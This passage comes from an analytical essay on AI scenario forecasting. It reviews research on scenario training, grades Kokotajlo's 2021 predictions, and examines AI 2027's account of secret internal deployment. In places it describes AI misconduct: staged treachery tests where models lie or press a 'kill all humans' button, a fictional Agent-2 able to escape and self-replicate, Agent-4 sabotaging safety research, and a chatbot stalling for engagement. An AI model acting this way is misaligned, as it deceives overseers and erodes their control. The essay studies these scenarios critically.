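Scaling all the numbers down until they add up to 1 doesn't necessarily fix this. The foxes had to do something like it, and their forecasts still became less accurate, falling to about the level of the hedgehogs'. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. The expert then considers six ways it could break up and gives each 10%. Breaking up now has 60% and staying together still has 70%, which adds up to 130%. Scaled down to 100%, the probability of a breakup is 46%. It rose from 30%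 only because the expert thought of more ways for Canada to break up than to stay together.

AI scenarios are vulnerable to the same error. Authors usually write about change, and a year in which AI progress slows and governments cope imperfectly gives them little to write about. An author can easily come up with ten routes to disaster and one vague paragraph about things going fine. The ten routes may all be worth studying, but their number is weak evidence about the probability of disaster.

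The exercise didn't help the hedgehogs much either, because it failed to open their minds. The reviewer concludes that people who recommend scenarios and premortems should consider the possible harm to some forecasters.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, later ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to scenario training, probability training or no training. Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes.

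In scenario training, people learned to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. They also learned not to predict too much change, and not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. In probability training, people learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch out for overconfidence.

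The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

Scenario training made forecasts more accurate than no training, and probability training helped more. The table shows how much each kind of training lowered the average first-year Brier score, compared with no training, on questions open for at least a month. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' predictions, and some worked in teams.

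| Forecasters | Scenario training, first week | Scenario training, middle two weeks | Probability training, first week | Probability training, middle two weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| In teams | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Scenario training apparently helped most in the first week. Imagining different futures may be more useful when there is little news to go on, although these differences are small and could partly be chance. The project kept probability training in the second year and dropped scenario training. The course notes *Better forecasting* give a more favorable summary of a later analysis, in which both kinds of training improved accuracy by about 10%.

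The result is encouraging for scenario writers, since it shows that people can learn to imagine more futures without becoming worse forecasters. But the instructors taught imagination and restraint together, so we can't tell which helped. The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, while *AI 2027* covered more than two years. The organizers also wrote the questions, so forecasters got no credit for noticing what the organizers had failed to ask about.

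One question shows how relying on past frequencies can go wrong. The organizers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the past frequency of such events, and went lower as the months passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams got an average score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The low estimates may still have been reasonable, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But a government that heard only the number would have learned nothing about fishing disputes, while a short story about one might have prompted it to look at how coast guards board fishing boats.

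### Twenty steps at 90% each

Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of coming true. If each step has a 95% chance, that rises to about 36%. Each step would need a chance of almost 97% for the whole scenario to be as likely as not.

People are also bad at judging which of their beliefs deserve around 90% confidence. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10 to 1 (about 91%), they were right only 66% of the time. If each of the twenty steps in a scenario had only a 66% chance of being right, the whole scenario would have a chance of about 1 in 4,000. Experienced forecasters would probably do better, but even modest overconfidence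 can add up over twenty steps.

Each step's probability has to be estimated as if all the earlier ones have happened, because a single cause can produce several failures. Engineers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had installed five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core, so that one could fail without the others. But the electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. If each system had a 1% chance of failing, someone who treated them as independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion. Writing out what happens during a fire, including where the cables run, is a good way to catch this mistake and correctly raise the estimate.

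The parts of a story can be likely even when the whole story is unlikely. In the twenty-step scenario, the chance that the first four steps all happen is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The fourth step is at least that likely, because it could also happen without one of the first three. Suppose this step is that a company uses its best model internally for months without telling any regulator. A sceptic can correctly say that the story will almost certainly not come true as written, but this step probably will still happen, and if nobody is working on it, it is a neglected problem.

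The ending has a guaranteed minimum probability of only 12%, although it too may be reached by other routes. A critic dismissing the ending or an author defending it has to consider those routes as well as the one story.

Sometimes writing a scenario reveals a problem that already exists. When the AI Futures Project wrote about an agreement between the United States and China, it realized that much of the technology for verifying the agreement didn't exist. Anyone could check this without estimating how likely the agreement was. The probability still matters for deciding how much money to spend on developing the technology.

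### Keeping the two questions apart

The evidence that detail distorts estimates is stronger than the evidence that it helps people notice problems. The experiments on Poland, the 1976 election and Canada, like the forecasting tournament, all concern how likely people think events are. None of them shows that detailed stories are a bad way to find problems, because the researchers had already chosen the events that people judged. The fault-tree experiment concerns noticing, but it mostly shows that readers overlook what isn't in front of them. The 1989 experiment shows that people can produce more reasons when they treat an event as certain. Only the torpedo study checked whether people came up with problems that planners had missed.

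A writer who has found a problem through a scenario should therefore estimate its likelihood separately from the story. The estimate should start from how often similar things have happened, if there is any record, and should include ways the problem could arise that aren't in the story. It would be even better to have someone who hasn't read the story make the estimate, since the writer has spent months imagining that it comes true.

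## A 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026, and how its worries fared

In August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, the story he wrote for the Vignettes Workshop. The last year it covers is nearly over, so people can now check it. Its technical predictions have held up well. His worries about what AI would do to people and politics have a more mixed record, and they matter more for judging whether scenarios find neglected risks.

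### The story, year by year

The table separates what Kokotajlo expected of the technology from what he worried about.

| Year | Technology and business | Worries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Models trained on images as well as text replace GPT-3. Chatbots are fun but erratic. | Almost none |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn it back in about a year. Hype is intense. | Almost half of the people concerned with AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030 |
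| 2024 | Models stop growing, the hype fades and the chip shortage eases. | AI propaganda and censorship spread, the US and China fight over chips, and some people's only friend is a chatbot |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts. Developers let models work longer before answering. | Staged tests of AI treachery give confusing results |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work. A new chip shortage begins. | The internet splits into ideological territories, and chatbots talk about their feelings |

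Kokotajlo expected developers to combine many calls to a language model into "bureaucracies", in which each call does one small job and passes on the result. People now call these agent frameworks. He also expected models to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, a technique now known as chain of thought.

Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 forecast with Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and got somewhat lucky with the exact years. He was wrong about how agents would arrive. He expected developers to train language models on games, but they mostly used math, coding and web research problems. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, but only against people who didn't know it was an AI.

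### Thirty-five grades

In February 2025 a reader on the forum LessWrong picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and gave each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
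| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published version's totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong are addition errors. It gives a mean grade of 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly counts imply about 1.34, with a fall from 1.67 for 2022 to 1.13 for 2024. By either overall figure, more than half of the predictions were right, which is impressive for a story whose author expected reality to diverge from it quickly.

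These grades are rough. One person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Other people judged some of the predictions differently. The LessWrong reader thought the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 was one of the most impressive, but Collier counts it as a miss. The same reader thought the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was among the worst, and someone else replied that it was completely right. Changing two grades from right to wrong would lower the mean by 0.11.

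The grades also weight every prediction equally, so "The hype is building" counts as much as the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which matched the research group Epoch AI's central estimate that June.

The grader had the impression that the specific technical claims did better than the claims about society. The grading also left out 2025 and 2026, when the treachery tests, the divided internet and the chatbots' feelings appear in the story. A good average for the first three years is therefore little evidence of how well the worries held up.

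### Propaganda and a divided internet

AI propaganda gets more space in the story than any other worry. In 2021 websites commonly tested two headlines to see which one got more clicks. Kokotajlo expected them to go further, with AI writing many versions of a whole article and learning from readers' reactions. Instead of counting clicks, some developers would then poll people at random to find out whether the material had moved them toward a certain opinion, and train their models to increase that effect. Political campaigns would do this a lot before the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris wins in the story. Social networks and chatbots would meanwhile nudge users away from views their owners disliked.

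The internet splits because propaganda and censorship models are expensive. A small company can't afford its own, so it rents Google's and accepts the censorship that comes with them. Many small filter bubbles merge into a few big ones. By 2026 the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin each control a territory online, and many Western governments are paralyzed because their politicians live in these bubbles too.

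Others had already written about AI propaganda, and Kokotajlo's story refers readers to a report on it by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. He added specifics, particularly the use of opinion polls as a training signal and the economic reason for bubbles to merge.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". No conservative coalition built its own internet. Elon Musk bought Twitter instead, and many left-wing users stayed. He thinks he may have gone wrong by assuming that technology companies would keep using moderation to favor the left, when some later switched sides and others became more neutral.

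The 2026 midterm elections are a more recent test. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times higher than in the 2024 cycle. That implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on them in 2024, so Kokotajlo had campaigns adopting AI at least one election too early. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted at least 164 AI-made ads by early September, up from 33 in May.

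PolitiFact describes an AI ad in which a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, says that Jesus was a radical feminist. Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, uses the race as an example of how little the ads achieved. One race is weak evidence, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads. But Republican-affiliated groups paid for 90% of the AI ads and the party still had a bad election, which would be surprising if the ads reliably changed minds.

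These ads also differ from what Kokotajlo described. They are ordinary attack ads with fabricated footage, and none of these reports mentions a campaign training a model on measured changes in opinion.

Foreign propaganda looks more like what the story described. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news articles under the names of seven invented reporters, and that some legitimate outlets had published them. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center also found that popular chatbots consistently dispute election conspiracy theories. This slightly resembles how the story's chatbots steer users toward approved views, but the story's chatbots do this covertly rather than by arguing openly about facts.

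The International AI Safety Report, a survey by independent experts, finds that AI-generated content measurably changes people's beliefs in experiments, and that models with more computing power change them more often, but it finds little evidence of manipulation at scale (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) adds that there is little evidence of internet users sharing such content widely.

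Kokotajlo remains unsure how wrong he was, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. Collier argued that people rarely change their core political beliefs and that developers have struggled to make a partisan chatbot. Kokotajlo answered that a competent company would tilt its model too slightly for outsiders to notice. That is possible, but it makes the worry hard to test. A reader of the interview went further and said the prediction had come true out of sight, through flattering chatbots, automated moderation and recommendation systems. But that is a different prediction from the 2021 story, which described openly separate territories and paralyzed governments.

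### The chip conflict

Kokotajlo gives the chip conflict only a few sentences. In his forecast, the United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle" by 2024, with export controls and tariffs, but the battle hardly slows progress in hardware. The prediction was right, although the United States imposed its broad controls on AI chips earlier, in October 2022. The concern wasn't new, since the United States had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020.

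He was wrong that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, mainly because new factories take longer to build than he assumed. The LessWrong grader counted seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three could make chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced ones.

In the same year, China's leaders move forward their plans to annex Taiwan because AI propaganda is working so well in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the story's main text never connects the annexation plans to the chip battle. Asking what each side would do next should have revealed the link, so writing the years in order didn't guarantee that the author would notice how these events affect each other.

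### Staged tests of treachery

In the story's 2025, AI safety researchers set up situations in which a model can apparently gain something by betraying people. Some models press a button labeled "kill all humans" or lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. The press covers these results excitedly, but few people change their minds, because anyone can pick examples that suit their argument. Other researchers can get the same models to refuse to press the button, or to explain that Islam is true.

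Collier says this happened a lot in 2025, including the arguments afterwards. It is the story's most accurate worry, and a useful one. Researchers had been writing for years about AI that behaves well until it can safely betray people, but Kokotajlo also predicted that the results of tests for such treachery would be too easy to dismiss.

He also included a partial remedy, telling Collier that the religious example was his control group. If a model will say anything under enough pressure, its willingness to press the button means less. He later tried to get ChatGPT to say that Islam is true and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. Another reader of the story pointed out that a proper control would apply the same amount of pressure in both cases. Someone designing a treachery test can use this, so it counts as specification.

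### Chatbots as friends

Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and that many would treat them as friends. He now says the number is in the billions. The Guardian put AI companions in the headline of its article on the safety report.

But he hardly treated companionship as a risk. His forecast for 2024 includes a stereotype of a naive man in a basement who thinks his chatbot is conscious, and this stereotype helps to cool the hype. In his forecast for 2026, companionship is a selling point, and one companion plays video games alongside its user. Processing video is expensive and would bring in little extra money, so that product didn't arrive. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic about the business.

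In the story, chatbot friends harm nobody. The nearest case is a model that stalls to prolong a conversation because its developers rewarded length. The developers notice the stalling and easily correct it. Kokotajlo now reports that someone at OpenAI thinks the company's product teams basically train ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. If that is right, the story was too optimistic about how readily a company would fix behavior that makes it money.

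### A question that came up in the writing

Kokotajlo ends the story by explaining, step by step, how chatbots come to say what they do about themselves. Users ask millions of times a day what it is like to be a chatbot. Uninformed answers disappoint them, so the company trains the model to give better-informed ones. Inconsistent answers embarrass the company, so it also trains the model to stick to one account. When an answer offends users, they post screenshots, and the company adjusts the training again. A flat denial of any feelings is boring, so competition favors chatbots that describe pain, pleasure and a wish for justice.

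By the end of the story, people have a detailed account of the chatbot's inner life but no reason to trust that account. The chatbot may be honest, deceiving itself, or lying, or it may have no feelings. Anyone who knows which of these is true cannot convince others.

Kokotajlo gave this to Collier as an example of why scenario writing is useful: "I only thought to ask the question once I had written this scenario." His account is usefully specific, but he gave it more than four years later and already believed in the method.

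He also said that nobody had asked the question at the time, which is only partly true. In 2017 the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had proposed a test for AI consciousness that required keeping the AI away from what humans say about consciousness, since it might otherwise just repeat it. So they had already stated the basic problem with believing a machine's account of itself. Kokotajlo added that commercial pressures from users, public embarrassment and competition also shape the account, and this addition is the closest the story comes to a discovery.

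In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, based mostly on what it had told him. Companies then trained chatbots to deny having feelings, as in an early stage of the 2021 forecast's story, but their approaches later diverged. In its published constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic avoids enforcing a denial, partly because the denial might be false or become false, while OpenAI presents its model more as a tool.

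Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the outcome more than once. In October 2023 he decided that a few big companies would dominate the market and could agree to keep their chatbots quiet about such things. Anthropic's constitution later made him wonder whether his original view had been right. Collier doubts that competition explains the difference, because Anthropic and xAI seem to have acted on conviction. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

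The story also left out a feedback loop, which Kokotajlo says he didn't predict. In 2025 some users spread quasi-spiritual texts in which chatbots described their own awakening, a trend known as spiralism. Such texts can enter the training data of later models, which then produce more of them.

### A list of 21 risks from the same year

A list of risks made at the same time gives some idea of what the story form contributed. In December 2021, 23 researchers, mostly at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 21 risks. They collected the risks from research in several fields, civil society groups, news reports and their own experience. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, so they and Kokotajlo could see roughly the same technology.

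| Concern | *What 2026 looks like* | Weidinger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI propaganda | Yes | Yes |
| Internet split into territories | Yes | Only as polarization and echo chambers |
| US-China chip conflict | Yes | No |
| Ambiguous tests of treachery | Yes | No |
| Chatbots as friends | Yes, with little harm | Yes, as a cause of misplaced trust and lost privacy |
| Chatbots' accounts of their feelings | Yes | No |
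| Fraud and impersonation | No | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | No | Yes |
| Discrimination and stereotypes | No | Yes |
| False medical or legal advice | No | Yes |

The survey is much better on harm to individual users. Kokotajlo mostly predicted that chatbot friends would be popular, while the survey makes clear why they could be dangerous. In one of its invented dialogues, an anxious person asks for a therapist or a friend, and a chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. The survey also cites a test in which doctors asked a medical chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot agreed.

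The survey also covers the story's two most serious omissions, fraud and cyberattacks. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues classed both as risks they anticipated but hadn't yet observed. Inside Privacy reports growing criminal use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), gives cyberattacks as its example of malicious use.

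At least one reader of Kokotajlo's story thought of cyberattacks, in a comment that spent half an hour's work listing other possibilities. The entry for 2026 described AI that had become very good with hacking tools and did enough damage to destabilize the world, after people who worried about AI had done little to prepare. The rest of the list was uneven. For example, it had models solving only about 40% of a set of competition math problems in 2024, when the best ones solved over 90%. But the quick list still included a major risk missing from the carefully written story, which follows chatbots and propaganda from year to year and has no event that leads to hacking.

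The story shows better than the survey how developments combine. Two of the three concerns that the survey lacks, the ambiguous tests and the chatbots' accounts of themselves, come from following people's reactions for several rounds. A researcher runs a test, the press reports it, and a critic produces the opposite result. Such a chain doesn't fit easily into a list of harms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the survey, though, because it deliberately excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away. The story and the survey both missed the fabricated footage of the midterms, but only the survey had ruled it out of scope, by excluding models that combine language with images or video.

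### The missing year

Kokotajlo found the 2027 instalment, which included an AI takeover, difficult and confusing to write, and he never published it. He expected a singularity, meaning technological change too fast for people to follow, by about 2029.

He later disclosed this because many readers who expected such AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story about right. He thought the capabilities it describes for 2026 already meant that something drastic was about to happen, but those readers had not drawn that conclusion. Their agreement with the events therefore doesn't support the ending, and some of them might have read the first five years more critically if they had known where the story was going.

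The published years of the story are good evidence that Kokotajlo could extrapolate AI technology several years ahead, and weaker evidence that he could predict what governments, campaigns and companies would do with it. They are almost no evidence on whether he is right about takeover, which depends on events after the story ends. Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should count for something but not everything in judging *AI 2027*, which required predicting more technological transitions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI progress in 2025 was slower than in that scenario.

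We also can't say how unusual the record is. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That would be a fair comparison, but few people wrote such detailed stories then, and forecasts that came true are more likely to be remembered than those that didn't.

The gap also limits what we can learn from the story about scenario writing. Kokotajlo stopped at the takeover, where he would have had to explain what the AI systems did, who noticed and why nobody stopped them. If writing out each step exposes neglected problems, writing out these steps should have exposed the most.

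## AI research automated in secret inside companies

Most of *AI 2027* covers the year 2027, which Kokotajlo left out of his 2021 story. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that keeps its best AI for its own research. As the research speeds up, the AI becomes more valuable inside the company, so people outside hear about it later and in less detail.

### What OpenBrain keeps to itself

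At first, competition keeps the public fairly well informed. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 in late 2025 to be especially good at AI research, and releases it in early 2026 because rivals have caught up with its older model. It releases a cheaper version in late 2026.

This pattern changes with Agent-2 in January 2027. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but withholding it also suits the company, which wants to concentrate on research. About 250 people are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do. Fifty are government officials and 200 work for OpenBrain, including only ten who work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the intended goals. Chinese spies also know, and China steals the model in February.

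In the scenario, most of the US government knows little more than the public. OpenBrain briefs the White House and the Pentagon because it thinks only the executive branch could stop it. The British government's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the institute doesn't see models used only inside the company. When a Pentagon contract requires security clearances, some employees who sympathize with AI safety are fired for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

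By July, rivals have nearly reached the level OpenBrain was at in January, and OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its current model. In September it is using Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and secretly sabotages safety work. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the New York Times. In the darker ending, a committee of managers and officials then votes 6–4 to keep using it.

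### How far behind the public falls

The progress multiplier, the story's measure of how much AI speeds up algorithmic research, rises from 1.5 to 50 in under two years.

| Date in the story | Best internal system | Multiplier | OpenBrain's best public model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
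| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | about 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved again | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

The June figure is inferred from OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, which in August is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10.

Suppose each multiplier holds until the next one in the table. From January to the end of June 2027, OpenBrain makes 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 28 months of algorithmic progress in six months, while its customers are still using a model from 2026. The release of Agent-3-mini in July closes much of the gap between OpenBrain's internal and public models. In August and September, OpenBrain makes another 25 + 50 = 75 months of progress, or more than six years, by the time of the leak.

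That overstates the gap in what the AI can do. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which the team considers about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up in the same way. If that half continues at its normal pace, the two months amount to about three years of ordinary progress.

The later multipliers are also guesses. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, but they speed up progress only about 50 times because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Someone who expects a worse chip shortage would choose smaller multipliers. But at any multiplier above 1, keeping a model secret for three months puts the public more than three months behind, and at Agent-2's multiplier it puts them nine months behind in algorithms.

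### What others had written by April 2025

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He did not have a particular company or date in mind. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built an economic model of the process to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it. His central estimate was about three years.

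Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to specific dates and companies in the June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". The series predicts that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that huge numbers of automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. Aschenbrenner also criticizes AI companies for protecting their secrets badly. In mid-2026, *Situational awareness: a two-year scorecard* listed the 2027 prediction as still open, with 18 months to go, and judged that AI revenue was well behind Aschenbrenner's rough projection.

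The argument about secrecy was in print by January 2025, three months before *AI 2027*. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to safety policies based on testing a model just before its release, as if it were a car or a toy. Before release, thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, or it can pursue its own goals and sabotage research. METR adds that companies increase these risks by developing models in secret and announcing them only on release. It recommends testing models before wide internal use, monitoring that use, and protecting whistleblowers better.

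*AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that AI safety researchers had for years discussed automated AI research as the most important dangerous capability, with internal deployment as their main concern, so the scenario did not discover this risk. Its website says that describing the whole scenario made the team notice questions they hadn't considered, but it doesn't connect this to any passage about internal deployment.

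The footnote also describes OpenBrain using dangerous research ability as a reason to tell the public less, an idea that the earlier texts don't develop. Researchers had treated such ability as a reason for more disclosure. There was a partial precedent in 2019, when OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model, citing possible misuse. But OpenAI still announced and described GPT-2, whereas OpenBrain keeps Agent-2's abilities secret.

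Two other details in the story could change what someone does. The British agreement fails because of how it defines one word, and a government lawyer can look for the same definition in a real agreement. OpenBrain publishes a model when rivals get close, so the company with the longest lead has the least reason to publish anything. Both details are specification, but the second is more valuable because it helps readers predict when public information is likely to become scarce.

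Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, published "AI Behind Closed Doors" in the same month as *AI 2027*. The report is about the governance of internal deployment and covers much of the same ground without telling a story. Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies. Researchers are a company's scarcest resource, and automating their work in private speeds up the company's progress while sheltering it from regulators and competitors. The report compares internal deployment with how other industries handle dangerous products before selling them, looks at which existing laws might apply, and sketches two scenarios, one about loss of control and one about a hidden concentration of power.

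Apollo Research's *Our current governance efforts* calls internal deployment a neglected area. That was fair in early 2025 if "neglected" means that few laws dealt with it, though specialists had clearly noticed. A policy report and a story described the same problem in the same month, so finding it didn't require writing a story. The report is more useful to someone drafting a rule, but the story makes it easier to see why a rule that looks adequate in January might not be by September.

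### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave an overall grade of 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July. The grade is an average of some very different results.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
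| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Speedup of AI research from using AI | Steady growth | Well behind |

The benchmark was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the team made the prediction, and they expected it to rise 13 points, but it rose 2.5. The average across predictions depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gives the lowest figure, between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

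At 65% of the story's pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 at the earliest and end by about mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff would move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The low grade for research speed mostly reflects an overestimate of the starting point. The AI Futures Project wrote the story before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It later told a reader that it had set the speedup for early 2025 too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. AI did help researchers more as 2025 went on, though nobody could say exactly how much.

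Forecasters who hadn't written a scenario did about equally well. In a survey that Epoch AI wrote up, respondents expected a score of 88% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while the scenario's revenue figure was nearly right. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that writing a detailed scenario made the forecasts much better or any worse.

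### The curve that bent upwards

Some of the sharpest criticism was of the separate model the team used to predict when AI would automate coding. The model relied on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans. These horizons had been doubling every few months. The team thought each doubling would probably take less time than the last, which would make the curve bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

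A small change in this assumption has a large effect. If every doubling of the horizon takes five months, ten doublings take 50 months and make the horizon about a thousand times longer. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 33 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, because 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50. An AI with an infinite horizon could do a task of any length, so a model of this kind can predict full automation within a few years from almost any starting point.

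A reader of *AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like*, the Alignment Forum version of the story, asked why the team hadn't drawn an ordinary exponential, which would have delayed everything by years. Kokotajlo replied that the team had formed its views and mostly finished the story before METR published the graph. Their forecast gave some probability to both curves, and new results were already above the exponential. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal made a much longer version of the criticism and pointed out that a curve on a graph the team had shared didn't match its model.

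The error in drawing the graph affected the forecast's grades. METR's measurements for 2025 moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the April 2025 model in which coding is automated when it is in the story. The forecast would therefore seem to have failed if judged by the graph, but almost exactly right to someone who ran the model.

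The team later accepted part of the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and people strongly disagree about the shape of the time-horizon curve.

They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's version, AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast in August 2026, the part of the speedup above 1 doubled every five months, and full automation would correspond to a speedup of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028. A speedup of 20 is an easier end point to argue about than an infinite task. But the starting figure is still largely a judgment,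 because METR's experiments had found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while employees at Anthropic reported about 4.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, with a median of 2032 (FutureSearch, 2025). In *AI 2027 Update* (2026), it gave as its reasons research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at the leading companies, and government intervention.

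The commercial objection also applies to the story's secrecy. A company paying for enormous data centers needs customers, and customers want its best model. In the story, OpenBrain can afford to withhold its best models for half a year. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 organizations because of its hacking ability. FutureSearch compared this with OpenBrain's silo and moved its median forward, but only to 2031. The comparison is fair on access but weaker on secrecy, since Anthropic announced the model and published its test results.

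Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, changed his forecast much more. His median for automated coding was late 2029 in January 2026. It was mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and November 2027 in August. Lifland's August median was still January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. Revising a forecast is better than defending it, but any particular date is a poor basis for planning when a careful forecaster's median shifts by two years in seven months and colleagues with the same data disagree by another two.

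### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. Three months later they concluded, based on an investigation at Anthropic, that AI was speeding up research even more than in the story.

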